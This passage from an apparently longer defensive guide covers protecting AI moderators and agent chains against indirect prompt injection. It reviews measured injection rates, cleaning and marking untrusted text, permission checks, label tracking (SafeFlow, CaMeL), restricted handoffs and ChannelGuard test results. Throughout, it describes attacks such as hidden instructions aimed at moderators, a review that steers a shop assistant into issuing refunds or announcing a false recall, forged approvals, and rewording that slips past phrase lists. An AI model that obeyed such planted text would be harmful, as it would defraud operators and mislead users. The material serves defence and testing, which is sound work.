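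The experiment has other limits. Cloudflare inserted the comments with a script, and real attackers may write subtler ones. Cloudflare did not name the models, so operators cannot tell whether they use one of them, and nobody else can repeat the test exactly. Companies that host models may also alter requests and responses in ways that change the results. All 100 programs were malicious, so the experiment did not measure false alarms, and a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%.

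### How common injected text is

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much text of this kind is on the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection in 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They then reviewed the matches and removed innocent ones, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. People viewing the pages could not see 87% of the injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95%.

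Few of these injections were aimed at moderators. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, often to disrupt or deter programs that collect web pages. Visitors who left comments or posts wrote only 1.8%. In the full collection, 502 injections tried to force a positive review and 13 tried to obtain secrets. The real numbers are probably higher, because a phrase list misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

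Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of injections, so the increase may be from a small base. Most of what it found was pranks, experiments by website owners, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents. It found few advanced attacks.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites in 2026. One was written to make an agent with payment powers send $5,000. Sewani thinks templates shared between sites suggest organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

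Neither company documented an AI system carrying out the instructions. Even so, Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that they had reported attacks being executed against production systems. As with the scam advert, finding an injection on a live page does not show that a system obeyed it.

The web average is a poor guide for moderators because most web pages are not written to win approval. CVs are a closer comparison, since applicants benefit if a program scores them highly. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 CVs sent to a commercial screening company, in which about 1% contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the rate in Common Crawl, although the two studies used different methods. A site that reviews adverts or seller listings should expect a rate closer to the one for CVs.

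An operator can shield a moderator in six steps. The first two are to remove text that has no function and to keep content separate from instructions, and researchers have published tests of both. The other four are to ask narrow questions, split long material, compare claims with behaviour, and accept only a fixed verdict format. These four are based on reasoning and on Cloudflare's recommendations, and no one has published measurements of how much they help.

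### Removing text that has no function

The operator can delete a program's comments before the moderator reads the code. Cloudflare calls this "highly effective", but published no detection rates for programs with the comments removed. The operator can also strip a web page, advert or review of text that a human reader would not see. This would have removed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, since 87% of them were invisible to people.

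The cleaning program has to work out what is visible before it discards the formatting. Khodayari and colleagues showed why in an experiment with 13 language models and 100 pages, each containing a different injection. They gave each model every page in four forms, asked for a summary, and checked whether the model followed the injected instruction instead.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
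|---|---|---|
| Plain text with all formatting removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete response from the web server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The plain text still contained the hidden instructions but not the formatting that marked them as hidden, so they looked like part of the page. Small models followed 8% of the injections in this form. The figures for HTML and complete responses overstate the protection these formats give, because the inputs were too long for some models. The snapshot caused few failures and still cut successful injections by more than two-thirds, so it is better evidence that formatting helps. However, the models were writing summaries, and injections aimed at a moderator's verdict might work more or less often.

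Barach tested a more thorough cleaning program on CVs. It removes invisible text, replaces disguised characters with ordinary ones, and blanks out phrases that look like instructions to the screener. In a simulation, 16.7% of the attacks still worked after this cleaning. Every injection that escaped detection was in visible text. Barach sees this as a dilemma for attackers, who must either hide the text, which a program can remove, or leave it where a person may notice it. Visible text is a risk for attackers only if a person sometimes looks at the documents.

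Blanking out suspicious phrases also damages innocent content. Of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, only 43% were real injections. Sewani explains that people who write about prompt injection quote the phrases that attackers use, and Google had the same difficulty. A forum for security researchers should therefore use such phrases only to choose posts for closer checking.

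The operator should keep a record of what the program removed, because a hidden message to the reviewer is a sign of bad faith. Barach's system produces a risk score for staff as well as a cleaned document for the model. But hidden text also has honest uses, such as descriptions for blind visitors, so the operator should not block content only because it contains hidden text.

The site should publish the same version of the content that the moderator approved. If the site removes hidden text from a review before moderation but stores the original, a chat model may later read the hidden text, which no moderator has judged. If an advertiser controls a web page, the operator has to load it as a visitor would and check it again after approval.

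### Keeping content apart from instructions

Cleaning leaves visible instructions in place, so the operator also needs to show the moderator which text comes from outside. Barach's system puts the CV between two markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the CV so an applicant cannot end the marked section early. Instructions outside the markers tell the model to treat everything between them as untrusted data and not to follow any instructions there.

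In Barach's tests, this step alone stopped every attack. But the tests used 104 artificial documents and a simulated screener, which Barach had programmed to follow only instructions outside the markers. The result confirms that the system assembled its prompt correctly, but not that a real language model would ignore instructions inside the markers. An operator can get better evidence by giving the real moderator the same documents with and without injected text and counting how many verdicts change.

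A real model would probably do worse. In the gardening conversation described earlier, the style of a text affected a model's internal activity more than the tag around the text did. *PARSE* (2026), a study of documents that AI agents retrieve, notes that markers help with obvious injections but not with ones that resemble the rest of the document. Repeating the instructions after the document has a similar weakness, because the model still has to recognise which text came from the document. Another method is to have a program paraphrase the document first, but this also rewrites legitimate statements.

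According to Barach, the best evidence for separating instructions from data comes from models that developers have specially trained to do it. Operators who rent a model usually cannot train it this way, but those who run an open-weight moderator on their own server can, although training requires examples and expertise that small operators may lack.

The marked section should contain everything an outsider wrote, including account names, file names and link titles. Feedback on a verdict needs the same care, because Lu and colleagues found in an August 2026 paper that defensive instructions reduced the effect of false reviewer feedback but did not eliminate it. An operator should accept feedback only from authenticated staff and never rely on the text itself to identify the reviewer.

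Google does not expect any single measure to solve indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem anyone can solve and then move on from.

### Asking narrow questions

Cloudflare recommends asking specific questions, such as whether a program is a phishing page or a proxy that relays other people's traffic, rather than a general one, such as whether the program is abusive. It says this gives better results but provides no figures.

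The advice makes sense because a general question leaves the moderator to decide which evidence matters. If the question is whether a program is safe, the moderator may treat a reassuring statement in the program about its purpose as relevant. The statement is less relevant if the question is whether the program collects passwords and sends them to another site, because the moderator has to answer that from the code. The operator can also ask the moderator to identify the lines that support its answer and have an ordinary program check that those lines exist.

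Narrow questions can miss abuse that nobody thought to ask about. An operator can also ask a general question and send a program to staff when the general answer is "unsafe" but all the specific answers are "no". Cloudflare also suggests replacing the names programmers choose in their code with neutral ones such as "variable1", so that a harmless-sounding name cannot influence the answer.

### Splitting long material

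Detection in Cloudflare's experiment fell sharply as files grew, and more than a fifth of the longest inputs in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment produced no usable summary. Both results are reasons to give a moderator less text at a time, but neither study tested splitting long inputs into parts. When a program is too long, Cloudflare advises choosing carefully what to leave out and giving priority to the code that carries out the program's task over standard libraries and introductory text.

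An operator who leaves out a library must make sure it is the standard version, because attackers could otherwise hide malicious code in a file named after a well-known library. A program can compare the submitted copy with the one the library's developers published, and omit it only if the two are identical.

If the remaining code is too long, the operator can divide it into pieces and block the program if the moderator flags any of them. The pieces should overlap, and each should come with a short list of what the rest of the program does. Even so, the moderator may miss code that is harmful only in combination with a distant part of the program. The detection rate of nearly 100% for small files was measured on complete programs, so it may not apply to fragments of large ones.

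Splitting also increases false alarms. Suppose an operator divides a large program into six pieces and asks four questions about each. If every answer has an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, the chance that the moderator flags a harmless program is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁴ ≈ 0.21

or 21%. In practice the errors would probably overlap, which would make the rate lower, but the operator should measure it on complete programs and not on single pieces. A second check of the flagged pieces could reduce it.

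### Comparing claims with behaviour

Content often includes claims about itself, for example that a program only measures website traffic or that an advertiser has already passed a check. Cloudflare recommends comparing such claims with what the program does. The operator can run the program in isolation and record which addresses it contacts and what it sends. If the program's comments describe a traffic counter but it sends out passwords, the contradiction is a reason to block it.

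Cloudflare did not measure this step either, and a program may behave well during the test and badly later. The comparison still has an advantage over only reading the code, because misleading comments do not change what the program sends.

The same approach works for claims that a computer can look up. An advertising platform can check a claim of earlier approval in its own records and follow an advert's purchase button to see who gets paid. Many claims have no such record. Barach cites a finding that invented qualifications can influence CV screening more reliably than hidden instructions, because many systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education. This sorting places a false degree in the education field just as it would a real one.

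### Accepting only a fixed verdict format

The program that receives the moderator's verdict should accept only a short list of replies, such as "allow" and "block". It should treat any other reply as invalid, even an explanation that seems favourable. Otherwise, it might search a garbled reply for the word "allow" and find it in a passage that the moderator copied from the content.

A fixed format also limits what the moderator can pass to the next component. If the moderator's explanation goes to a chat model, an attacker may be able to get hostile text into it. The explanation can go to a staff log instead, as long as no program acts on it.

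A deceived moderator can still wrongly return "allow" in the required format. Some software can force a model to choose one of the permitted words, but this may turn a visible failure, such as Cloudflare's garbled replies, into a guess. An operator who forces a choice should therefore include a third option, such as "cannot judge".

### A review in the camping shop

Suppose a customer's review of a stove recommends a rival seller and includes a link. The shop's policy forbids this as spam, so the customer hides a message to the moderator in the review. The shop can apply the six steps before it publishes anything.

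| Step | What the shop does with the review |
|---|---|
| Remove text that has no function | Its program keeps only the text a shopper would see, and records the hidden message for staff |
| Keep content apart from instructions | It puts the visible text and the customer's display name between markers, after deleting any copies of the markers |
| Ask narrow questions | It asks separately about abuse, advertising, personal details and text addressed to software |
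| Split long material | It limits reviews to 2,000 characters, so the moderator can read each one whole |
| Compare claims with behaviour | It checks in its order records whether the customer bought the stove |
| Accept only a fixed verdict format | It accepts "allow", "block" or "cannot judge" for each question, and publishes only if all four answers are "allow" |

The moderator now reads a short review with a link to another seller and no hidden message, and the question about advertising should lead it to block the review. If the customer leaves the message visible, the cleaning program will not remove it, but the moderator may catch it with the question about text addressed to software. With that question, the moderator could also have caught the review containing instructions for AI assistants to announce a recall of the tent, even though that review broke none of the shop's original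 rules.

If the moderator approves a review, the shop stores the cleaned text and deletes the original from the part of the system that the assistant can search. Most of these steps use ordinary software and cost little. The four questions may need four requests to the moderator, so the shop might combine them into one request with four fixed answers if tests show that this does not reduce accuracy.

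A customer could still falsely claim in a review that the manufacturer has recalled the tent, without including any instructions. All four answers might then correctly be "allow". The order records would show that the customer bought the tent, but not whether the recall is real. To stop the false claim, the shop would have to check recalls with the manufacturer or prevent the assistant from announcing one based only on a review.

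## Limiting what a deceived component can do

Shielding makes a moderator harder to deceive, but some hostile text will still get through, so an operator should also plan for when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a language model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Text checks at each handoff, as in ChannelGuard, cannot guarantee this because they only work if they recognise the attack.

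Suppose the camping shop adds the refund agent described earlier, which takes requests from the assistant. A customer who wants his money back without returning his tent posts a review that tells AI assistants to request a refund for his order. When another shopper asks about the tent, the assistant retrieves the review and requests the refund, and the refund agent pays because it trusts the assistant.

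The shop can interrupt this attack by having ordinary code check every refund, by tracking which texts influenced a request, or by restricting what a component that reads reviews can pass on.

### Permission checked outside the models

An attacker may write a review that leads a language model to approve the wrong refund. The review cannot influence a program that only compares an order number with a customer's account, because that program does not take the review as input.

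In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (September 2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested this kind of check in a chain of four agents. The Supervisor, a fixed program, passes each task along. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator acts as a moderator and approves or rejects the task, and the Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each one three times.

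The Executor makes two checks before it acts. It first looks for a signed permit, which the paper calls a token. In simplified form, a permit contains

task, scope, nonce, HMAC(*k*; task, scope, nonce)

The scope lists the resources the action may access, and the nonce is a number that can be used only once. HMAC is a standard function that turns the other entries and a secret key *k* into a short code, which nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The code no longer matches if an attacker alters the task or scope, and the Executor detects a reused permit by its nonce.

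The Executor then checks a policy that defines which actions are allowed on which resources. This check does not use the Validator's assessment or the retrieved text.

Safin and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval every time. The routine had the secret key, so it could sign valid permits. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document containing the false claim that another agent had already approved the task, and the Validator read the Researcher's summary.

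They measured the damage at two points. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The *Judgment Bypass Rate* (JBR) measures whether the attack defeated the Validator:

JBR = *N*(bypassed) / *N*(attacked)

Here *N*(attacked) is the number of unsafe tasks under attack, and *N*(bypassed) is the number in which the attack skipped or overcame the Validator's review.

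| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Planted document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the checks on, the forged approvals caused no unsafe actions, even though the Validator had failed completely. An operator who measured only unsafe actions might conclude that the moderator had resisted the attack. The researchers had replaced the Validator, so the JBR of 100% does not measure how easily an attacker could deceive a real one.

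The planted document never got an unsafe task approved, but it made the Validator block about half of the safe ones. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service. The Executor's checks cannot prevent this, since they can only block more tasks. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably due to chance.

To reduce these false alarms, Safin and colleagues added another call to the same language model, which removed claims of earlier approval from the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, or about three of 72, and the Executor stopped them all. These are the only cases the study reports in which the checks contained a mistake by a real language model.

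The researchers also tested each check separately against the attacker who held the secret key, using a single run of the 60 tasks. With only the permit check, every unsafe task went through, as with no checks, because a valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the permit, but not that the action is allowed. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task.

Permits may still stop attackers who lack the key from forging or reusing an approval, though Safin and colleagues leave testing this to future work. An operator who uses permits should keep the key away from any component that reads untrusted text.

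The policy check let no unsafe task through, but the tests may overstate how well it would work in practice. In the main tests, the researchers derived the policy from the same labels they used to score the results, so it could not be wrong. They repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of allowed actions and resources, and again no unsafe task went through. The same group wrote both the tasks and the list, though, and the list agreed with all 60 labels. The study shows that ordinary code can enforce a policy even when the moderator is deceived, but the operator still has to write a correct policy.

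### Labels that follow the text

A permission check covers the action a component requests but not what prompted the request. A shop might therefore also want to know whether a refund request came from the shopper or from text in a stranger's review.

The simplest way to use this information is to treat a whole conversation as untrusted once the assistant has read a review. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes *fences*, which remove every tool that an injection could misuse, no later than when an agent first reads untrusted text. A session fence returns the tools only in a new session. The shop's assistant would lose its refund tool whenever it retrieved reviews, and a shopper who then wanted a refund would have to start a new conversation.

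More detailed tracking attaches labels to individual pieces of text. SafeFlow, which Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) introduced in July, uses seven labels by default. Two mark sensitive data and login credentials. Four mark risky actions: sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and making destructive changes. The seventh marks text that may override an agent's instructions.

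SafeFlow's algorithm works as follows:

1. A language model labels the user's request, with help from word patterns and information about the available tools.
2. A planner divides the request into tasks for different agents. Ordinary code draws a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies the labels along each connection, including when an agent rewrites or summarises a text.
3. For each point in the graph, a language model gathers the relevant evidence from earlier messages and tool calls.
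4. Low-risk or reversible steps can run immediately, but the system holds back irreversible ones.
5. Ordinary code examines the complete graph and decides whether to release each action it has held back.
6. The system records which path and labels led to the decision.

The release rule in step 5 is

release(*a*) = necessary(*a*) ∧ authorised(*a*) ∧ ¬forbidden(*a*)

The system releases an action only if the task requires it, its target is authorised and no forbidden path leads to it. A model's explanation can supply evidence but cannot remove a label.

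In one example, a user asks a group of agents to read a configuration file, extract a login token and email it. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the extract and a third drafts the email. Each step could be harmless on its own, but the text keeps its credential label through to the email. Credentials may not reach an outside recipient, so SafeFlow blocks the email.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. It reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the best of three competing defences reduced it to 27.5%. Those defences judged prompts and pending actions without using the record of messages between agents. When Dai and colleagues let only three of SafeFlow's seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose to 22.8%. This is better evidence than the comparison with other defences that passing labels between agents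 matters, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

Attackers can also target the labelling. They succeeded 21% to 25% of the time when they hid the evidence for a label, split the harmful goal among agents, or disguised tools and targets. The strongest of four published jailbreak methods succeeded 32.3% of the time. The final rules run in ordinary code, but they cannot block a path if the language model failed to label its source.

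CaMeL, a system from 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted data. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, a privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined one reads the untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

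CaMeL expresses the plan as a short computer program. For the shopper's question about a rocky campsite, the program might be:

```
reviews = search_reviews("tent", "stony ground")
summary = quarantined_model("What do buyers report?", reviews)
reply(shopper, summary)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before the system opens any reviews. They contain no refund command, and a review cannot add one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) also recommends planning first, but with a simpler fixed list of steps instead of a program. With either method, a hostile review can still change the summary, so the shopper might hear about a false recall.

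*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in agents' tasks. The threat model assumes the user is trustworthy and excludes attacks that only produce misleading text. CaMeL's developers showed that CaMeL can leak information indirectly. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, the error reveals that the secret has that value.

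These results don't show which system is safer, because SafeFlow's tests included harmful requests from users, whom CaMeL trusts. The systems differ mainly in how they assign labels. SafeFlow relies on a language model to recognise risky content, so clever wording may remove a label. CaMeL's interpreter labels a value by its origin, so a text from the review store keeps its label however it is worded. But SafeFlow lets agents adapt their work as they go and judges the result before anything irreversible happens, while CaMeL must decide the structure of the work in advance.

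Labels based on origin can also fail. Someone has to decide which sources to trust, and a user may paste a stranger's text into a request that the system trusts. Narisetty and colleagues note that in one deployed form of FIDES, another tracking system, text that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. The shop should treat unlabeled text as untrusted.

A text can also influence an action without supplying any of its details. Suppose a program refunds the current shopper's order if any review reports a defect. The order number and amount come from the shop's records, but the reviewer decides whether the refund happens. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, which checks the origin of every value given to a tool, and acknowledges that PACT does not stop a model from calling a dangerous tool with trusted values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds a related gap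 in how FIDES protects secrets, because FIDES ignores what a program's path can reveal. The shop can avoid the problem by forbidding any refund decision that depends on a review, wherever the order number comes from.

### Values from a fixed list

An operator can also stop hostile text from reaching other components by letting the component that reads it return only a few types of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a list written in advance. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns these values to a privileged model, which chooses the actions. The quarantined model may follow an injected instruction, but it cannot pass the instruction to the privileged model.

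In the shopping example, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the number of reviews and the median of each score.

Jacob and colleagues compared ordinary and restricted versions of three agents. The shopping agent had to find the right product for each of 500 requests. The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of people, while attackers tried to get private details from it. The third agent tried to fix 180 software bugs from written reports, and in the attack runs every report also contained an instruction to create an unrelated file.

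| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attack success rate is zero by design because the privileged model never receives the attacker's words. However, the agent loses any useful information that doesn't fit into the permitted values. A meeting time fits easily into a list of time slots, but a bug report loses most of its explanation when the agent receives only a category, file names and line numbers.

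The remaining danger is that a hostile review can cause the quarantined model to return a false value, such as a support score of 0 for an excellent tent. The review may not need to contain an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that hostile content can also steer a model's judgment without one. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

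The shop can limit the effect of a false value by combining several reviews. If five honest reviews score 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 8 and the mean is 7.6. Adding a hostile score of 0 lowers the median to 7.5 and the mean to about 6.3. The median is therefore less affected by a single hostile review, but it offers no protection if that review is the product's only one or if fake reviews outnumber honest ones.

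The number of permitted values also limits how much an attacker can communicate. A handoff with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or about 6.9 bits, which is less than one ordinary text character. A long list of such scores could carry a coded message, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists.

The meaning of the allowed values matters as much as their number. If the shop lets the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether a refund is due, a hostile review can get a refund by changing that one answer. The values should describe the review, for example by naming the part of the tent it discusses, and a component that hasn't read the review should make decisions about money.

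### The refund attack in the shop

The shop can use all three defences against the hostile review. The table shows how each would work if the other two were absent.

| Defence | What the shop builds | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | A refund program that requires a logged-in customer who owns the order, a warehouse record of the return, and a one-time permit created when the customer presses a confirmation button | The assistant requests the refund, but the shopper in the conversation does not own the order, so the program rejects the request |
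| Labels | A "customer text" label on everything the assistant writes after reading a review, and a rule against refunds based on labelled requests | The program rejects the request because of its label, whichever order it names |
| Narrow handoff | A quarantined model that reads each review and returns a topic from a list and a score from 0 to 10 | The assistant receives "tent, 2" and never sees the instruction |

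The attacker might try again by logging in and asking about the tent himself. He now owns the order and can press the button, but the warehouse has no record of a return, so the program still refuses. The permission check is weaker if the shop sometimes refunds damaged goods without a return, because no record proves the damage. The shop could send those cases to staff and show them the customer's own complaint but no text from reviews.

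The refund program should apply its rules to every request, including those from staff tools and other agents. If the refund agent can reach the payment system without going through the program, the attacker only has to deceive the agent.

With the narrow handoff, the assistant can tell a shopper only that reviewers gave the pegs a low score, not that the pegs bent in stony ground. The shop can recover that detail by displaying the review beside the answer. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the dual LLM pattern, the privileged model handles only a reference to the text, and ordinary software inserts the text afterwards. The shop should display the review without active links or images, since EchoLeak showed that displaying an answer can send data to an attacker.

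The shop could also use separate assistants for product questions and refunds, and let only the first one read reviews. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar furniture shop whose support chatbot reads only internal documents, and judge the risk of injection through those documents to be low. They still worry about customers' own messages, so the refund assistant would need the permission check too.

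Limiting what a shop's assistant can do does not stop a dishonest reviewer from giving a good tent a bad score, but he could have done that before the assistant existed.

### Lost usefulness and open-ended tasks

Limits on a component also prevent some legitimate work, and the table shows how much in three sets of tests. The CaMeL and Progent figures are for tasks under attack, while the SafeFlow figures are averages for harmless tasks.

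| System | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% | 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens |
| SafeFlow | 95% | 91% | 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds per harmful task |
| Progent | 45% | 27% | About 15 times as many model calls |

Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. In their test, Progent did not lower the completion rate for banking tasks, but it lowered the rate for tasks in the messaging service Slack from 47.5% to 20.8%.

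In the same test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though this may be partly because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops similar defences, warn that such systems have faced few independent tests by attackers who know how they work.

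The engineering work is harder to measure. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to choose the values for their bug-fixing agent. SafeFlow needs every tool to be wrapped in software that records what the tool does and can hold back its actions. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a large company may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. A shop that only needs to protect refunds can start with one program and a few rules.

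Critics object that these limits suit simple tasks but not open-ended ones, in which an agent has to read something before it can choose its next step. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the email is an invitation. The sender's text has to influence the action, so a rule against all such influence would make the task impossible.

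*AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of changing, open-ended tasks, supports this objection. Without a defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about half of the tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so AgentDyn's tasks were not much harder for the undefended model. Every defence tested with GPT-4o sharply reduced that share on AgentDyn, so the defences caused most of the loss.

CaMeL did worst in the AgentDyn tests. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), it completed no tasks with any model, and no attacks succeeded either. The lack of successful attacks is little evidence of security, because an agent that does nothing is immune to injection. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would have needed extensive new policies.

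Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept much of the objection. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable protection, and suggest building agents for particular jobs instead. This reply works well for the camping shop, which knows in advance what its assistant has to do, but it doesn't help a company whose product is a general-purpose agent.

Some tasks that look open-ended also require components to pass each other only limited information. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent let a stranger's email determine a meeting time, but only from a list of time slots, and it arranged as many meetings as the unrestricted agent.

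The system can also ask the user to confirm any action that untrusted text has influenced. The user can then still complete the task, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, so confirmation is weak protection if people are asked for it often. The shop can require it only for refunds and let the assistant answer questions without interruption.

Bug fixing remains hard to secure because the agent needs a stranger's explanation and can also change the code. An operator can accept a fall in the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%, or let the agent read the full report while it works on an isolated copy of the code. With the second option, the attacker may control the proposed change, so someone has to review it as carefully as a change from an unknown contributor.

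## Testing the whole chain and finding what stopped each attack

An operator who has chosen, shielded and confined the components of a chain still has to test them together. The test should show how many attacks fail and which component stops each one. Without knowing which component stopped an attack, the operator cannot tell which later changes to the chain are safe. The camping shop could proceed as follows.

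1. Decide which harm to prevent, and define it as an event that ordinary code can detect. The shop might choose a refund for goods that nobody returned, which would appear as a new entry in a test copy of its payment records.
2. List the entry points, using the map's column on who can write each text. In the shop, outsiders write reviews, display names and messages to the assistant.
3. Test each component separately with both attacks and harmless texts. Count misses, false alarms and replies that contain no usable verdict.
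4. Test the assembled chain by entering each attack where an attacker would. Also put some hostile reviews directly into the store, to see what happens after the review moderator misses one.
5. For each attempt, record the first component that stopped it, or that nothing did.
6. Remove the components one at a time and repeat the same attacks.
7. Repeat the whole test after any change of model or provider, and after changes to instructions or filter settings.

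Testing each component separately would not have revealed the false tent recall. But a test of the whole chain can hide a useless component if another one stops the attacks it misses. The Judgment Bypass Rate, described in the previous section, reveals this problem in a single moderator, and recording what stopped each attack reveals it in every component.

### ChannelGuard's checkpoints

Hossain and colleagues followed much of this procedure in July 2026 to test ChannelGuard, a set of checkpoints that developers add to their own application. In the test chain, a planner divides a general-knowledge question into subtasks. Three workers answer the subtasks using a tool and a shared memory, and a final model combines their answers. A verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates each worker's answer for safety.

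Each checkpoint compares the text passing through it with a list of 20 typical attack phrases. A small language model called an encoder turns every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. The risk score of a text *t* is

risk(*t*) = max cos(**e**(*s*), **e**(*b*))

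where *s* is any sentence in the text, *b* is any phrase on the list and **e** gives the vector. The maximum means that a single suspicious sentence gives even a long text a high score.

The checkpoint blocks a text that scores 0.60 or more and passes one that scores below 0.42. For scores in between, it keeps only the first two sentences of the text. The table shows the six places where ChannelGuard applies this rule, with results for three of the models tested.

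| Checkpoint | What it blocked |
|---|---|
| User's message to planner | 21 of 30 direct injections with GPT-5, 26 with Qwen and 25 with Llama |
| Planner's subtasks to workers | Few attacks |
| Tool output to workers | All 30 hostile tool outputs with each model |
| Shared memory to workers | 2 of 30 obvious injections with GPT-5, and all 30 with Qwen and Llama |
| Workers' answers to memory and verifier | 30 of 30 attempts to force the workers to agree with Qwen, and 11 with Llama |
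| Combined answers to final model | Nothing |

Hossain and colleagues ran the chain more than 5,700 times with five models: GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure service, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 30 questions for each kind of attack. An attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. Ordinary code can check this, but it would also count an answer as a success if it quoted the marker while refusing to obey.

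The next table shows the attack success rate for instructions placed in the user's message, both in their standard wording and reworded to avoid the listed phrases.

| Model | Standard wording, no checkpoints | Standard wording, ChannelGuard | Reworded, no checkpoints | Reworded, ChannelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen | 80% | 3% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama | 77% | 10% | 57% | 57% |

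ChannelGuard greatly reduced standard attacks on the open models but did almost nothing against reworded attacks. The phrase list seems to be the weak point, because a language-model classifier checking the same user messages stopped every reworded attack on Qwen and Llama, although 43% of those on GPT-5 got past it.

Shortening suspicious messages was also unreliable. When the first checkpoint shortened the user's message, between 41% and 77% of attacks failed, depending on the model. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this checkpoint should only block or pass messages, but they did not test that version.

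### Who gets credit for a safe outcome

To find out what stopped each attack, Hossain and colleagues wrote a program that reads the record of a run and looks for six outcomes in a fixed order:

1. The attack succeeded.
2. A checkpoint blocked a text.
3. The provider's filter blocked a request.
4. The verifier flagged an answer and the chain refused.
5. The final model refused.
6. The chain answered safely.

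The program checks for outcomes in order of priority, not time, and assigns the run to the first one it finds. If the provider's filter stops one worker and a checkpoint later blocks another, the program attributes the run to the checkpoint. An operator copying this method should therefore record when each component acted.

The table shows the results of 90 attacks on each model: 30 through tool output, 30 through obvious injections in memory, and 30 through memory entries with forged role labels. The last column combines the final three outcomes on the list.

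| Model | ChannelGuard | Attack succeeded | Checkpoint | Provider's filter | Other safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
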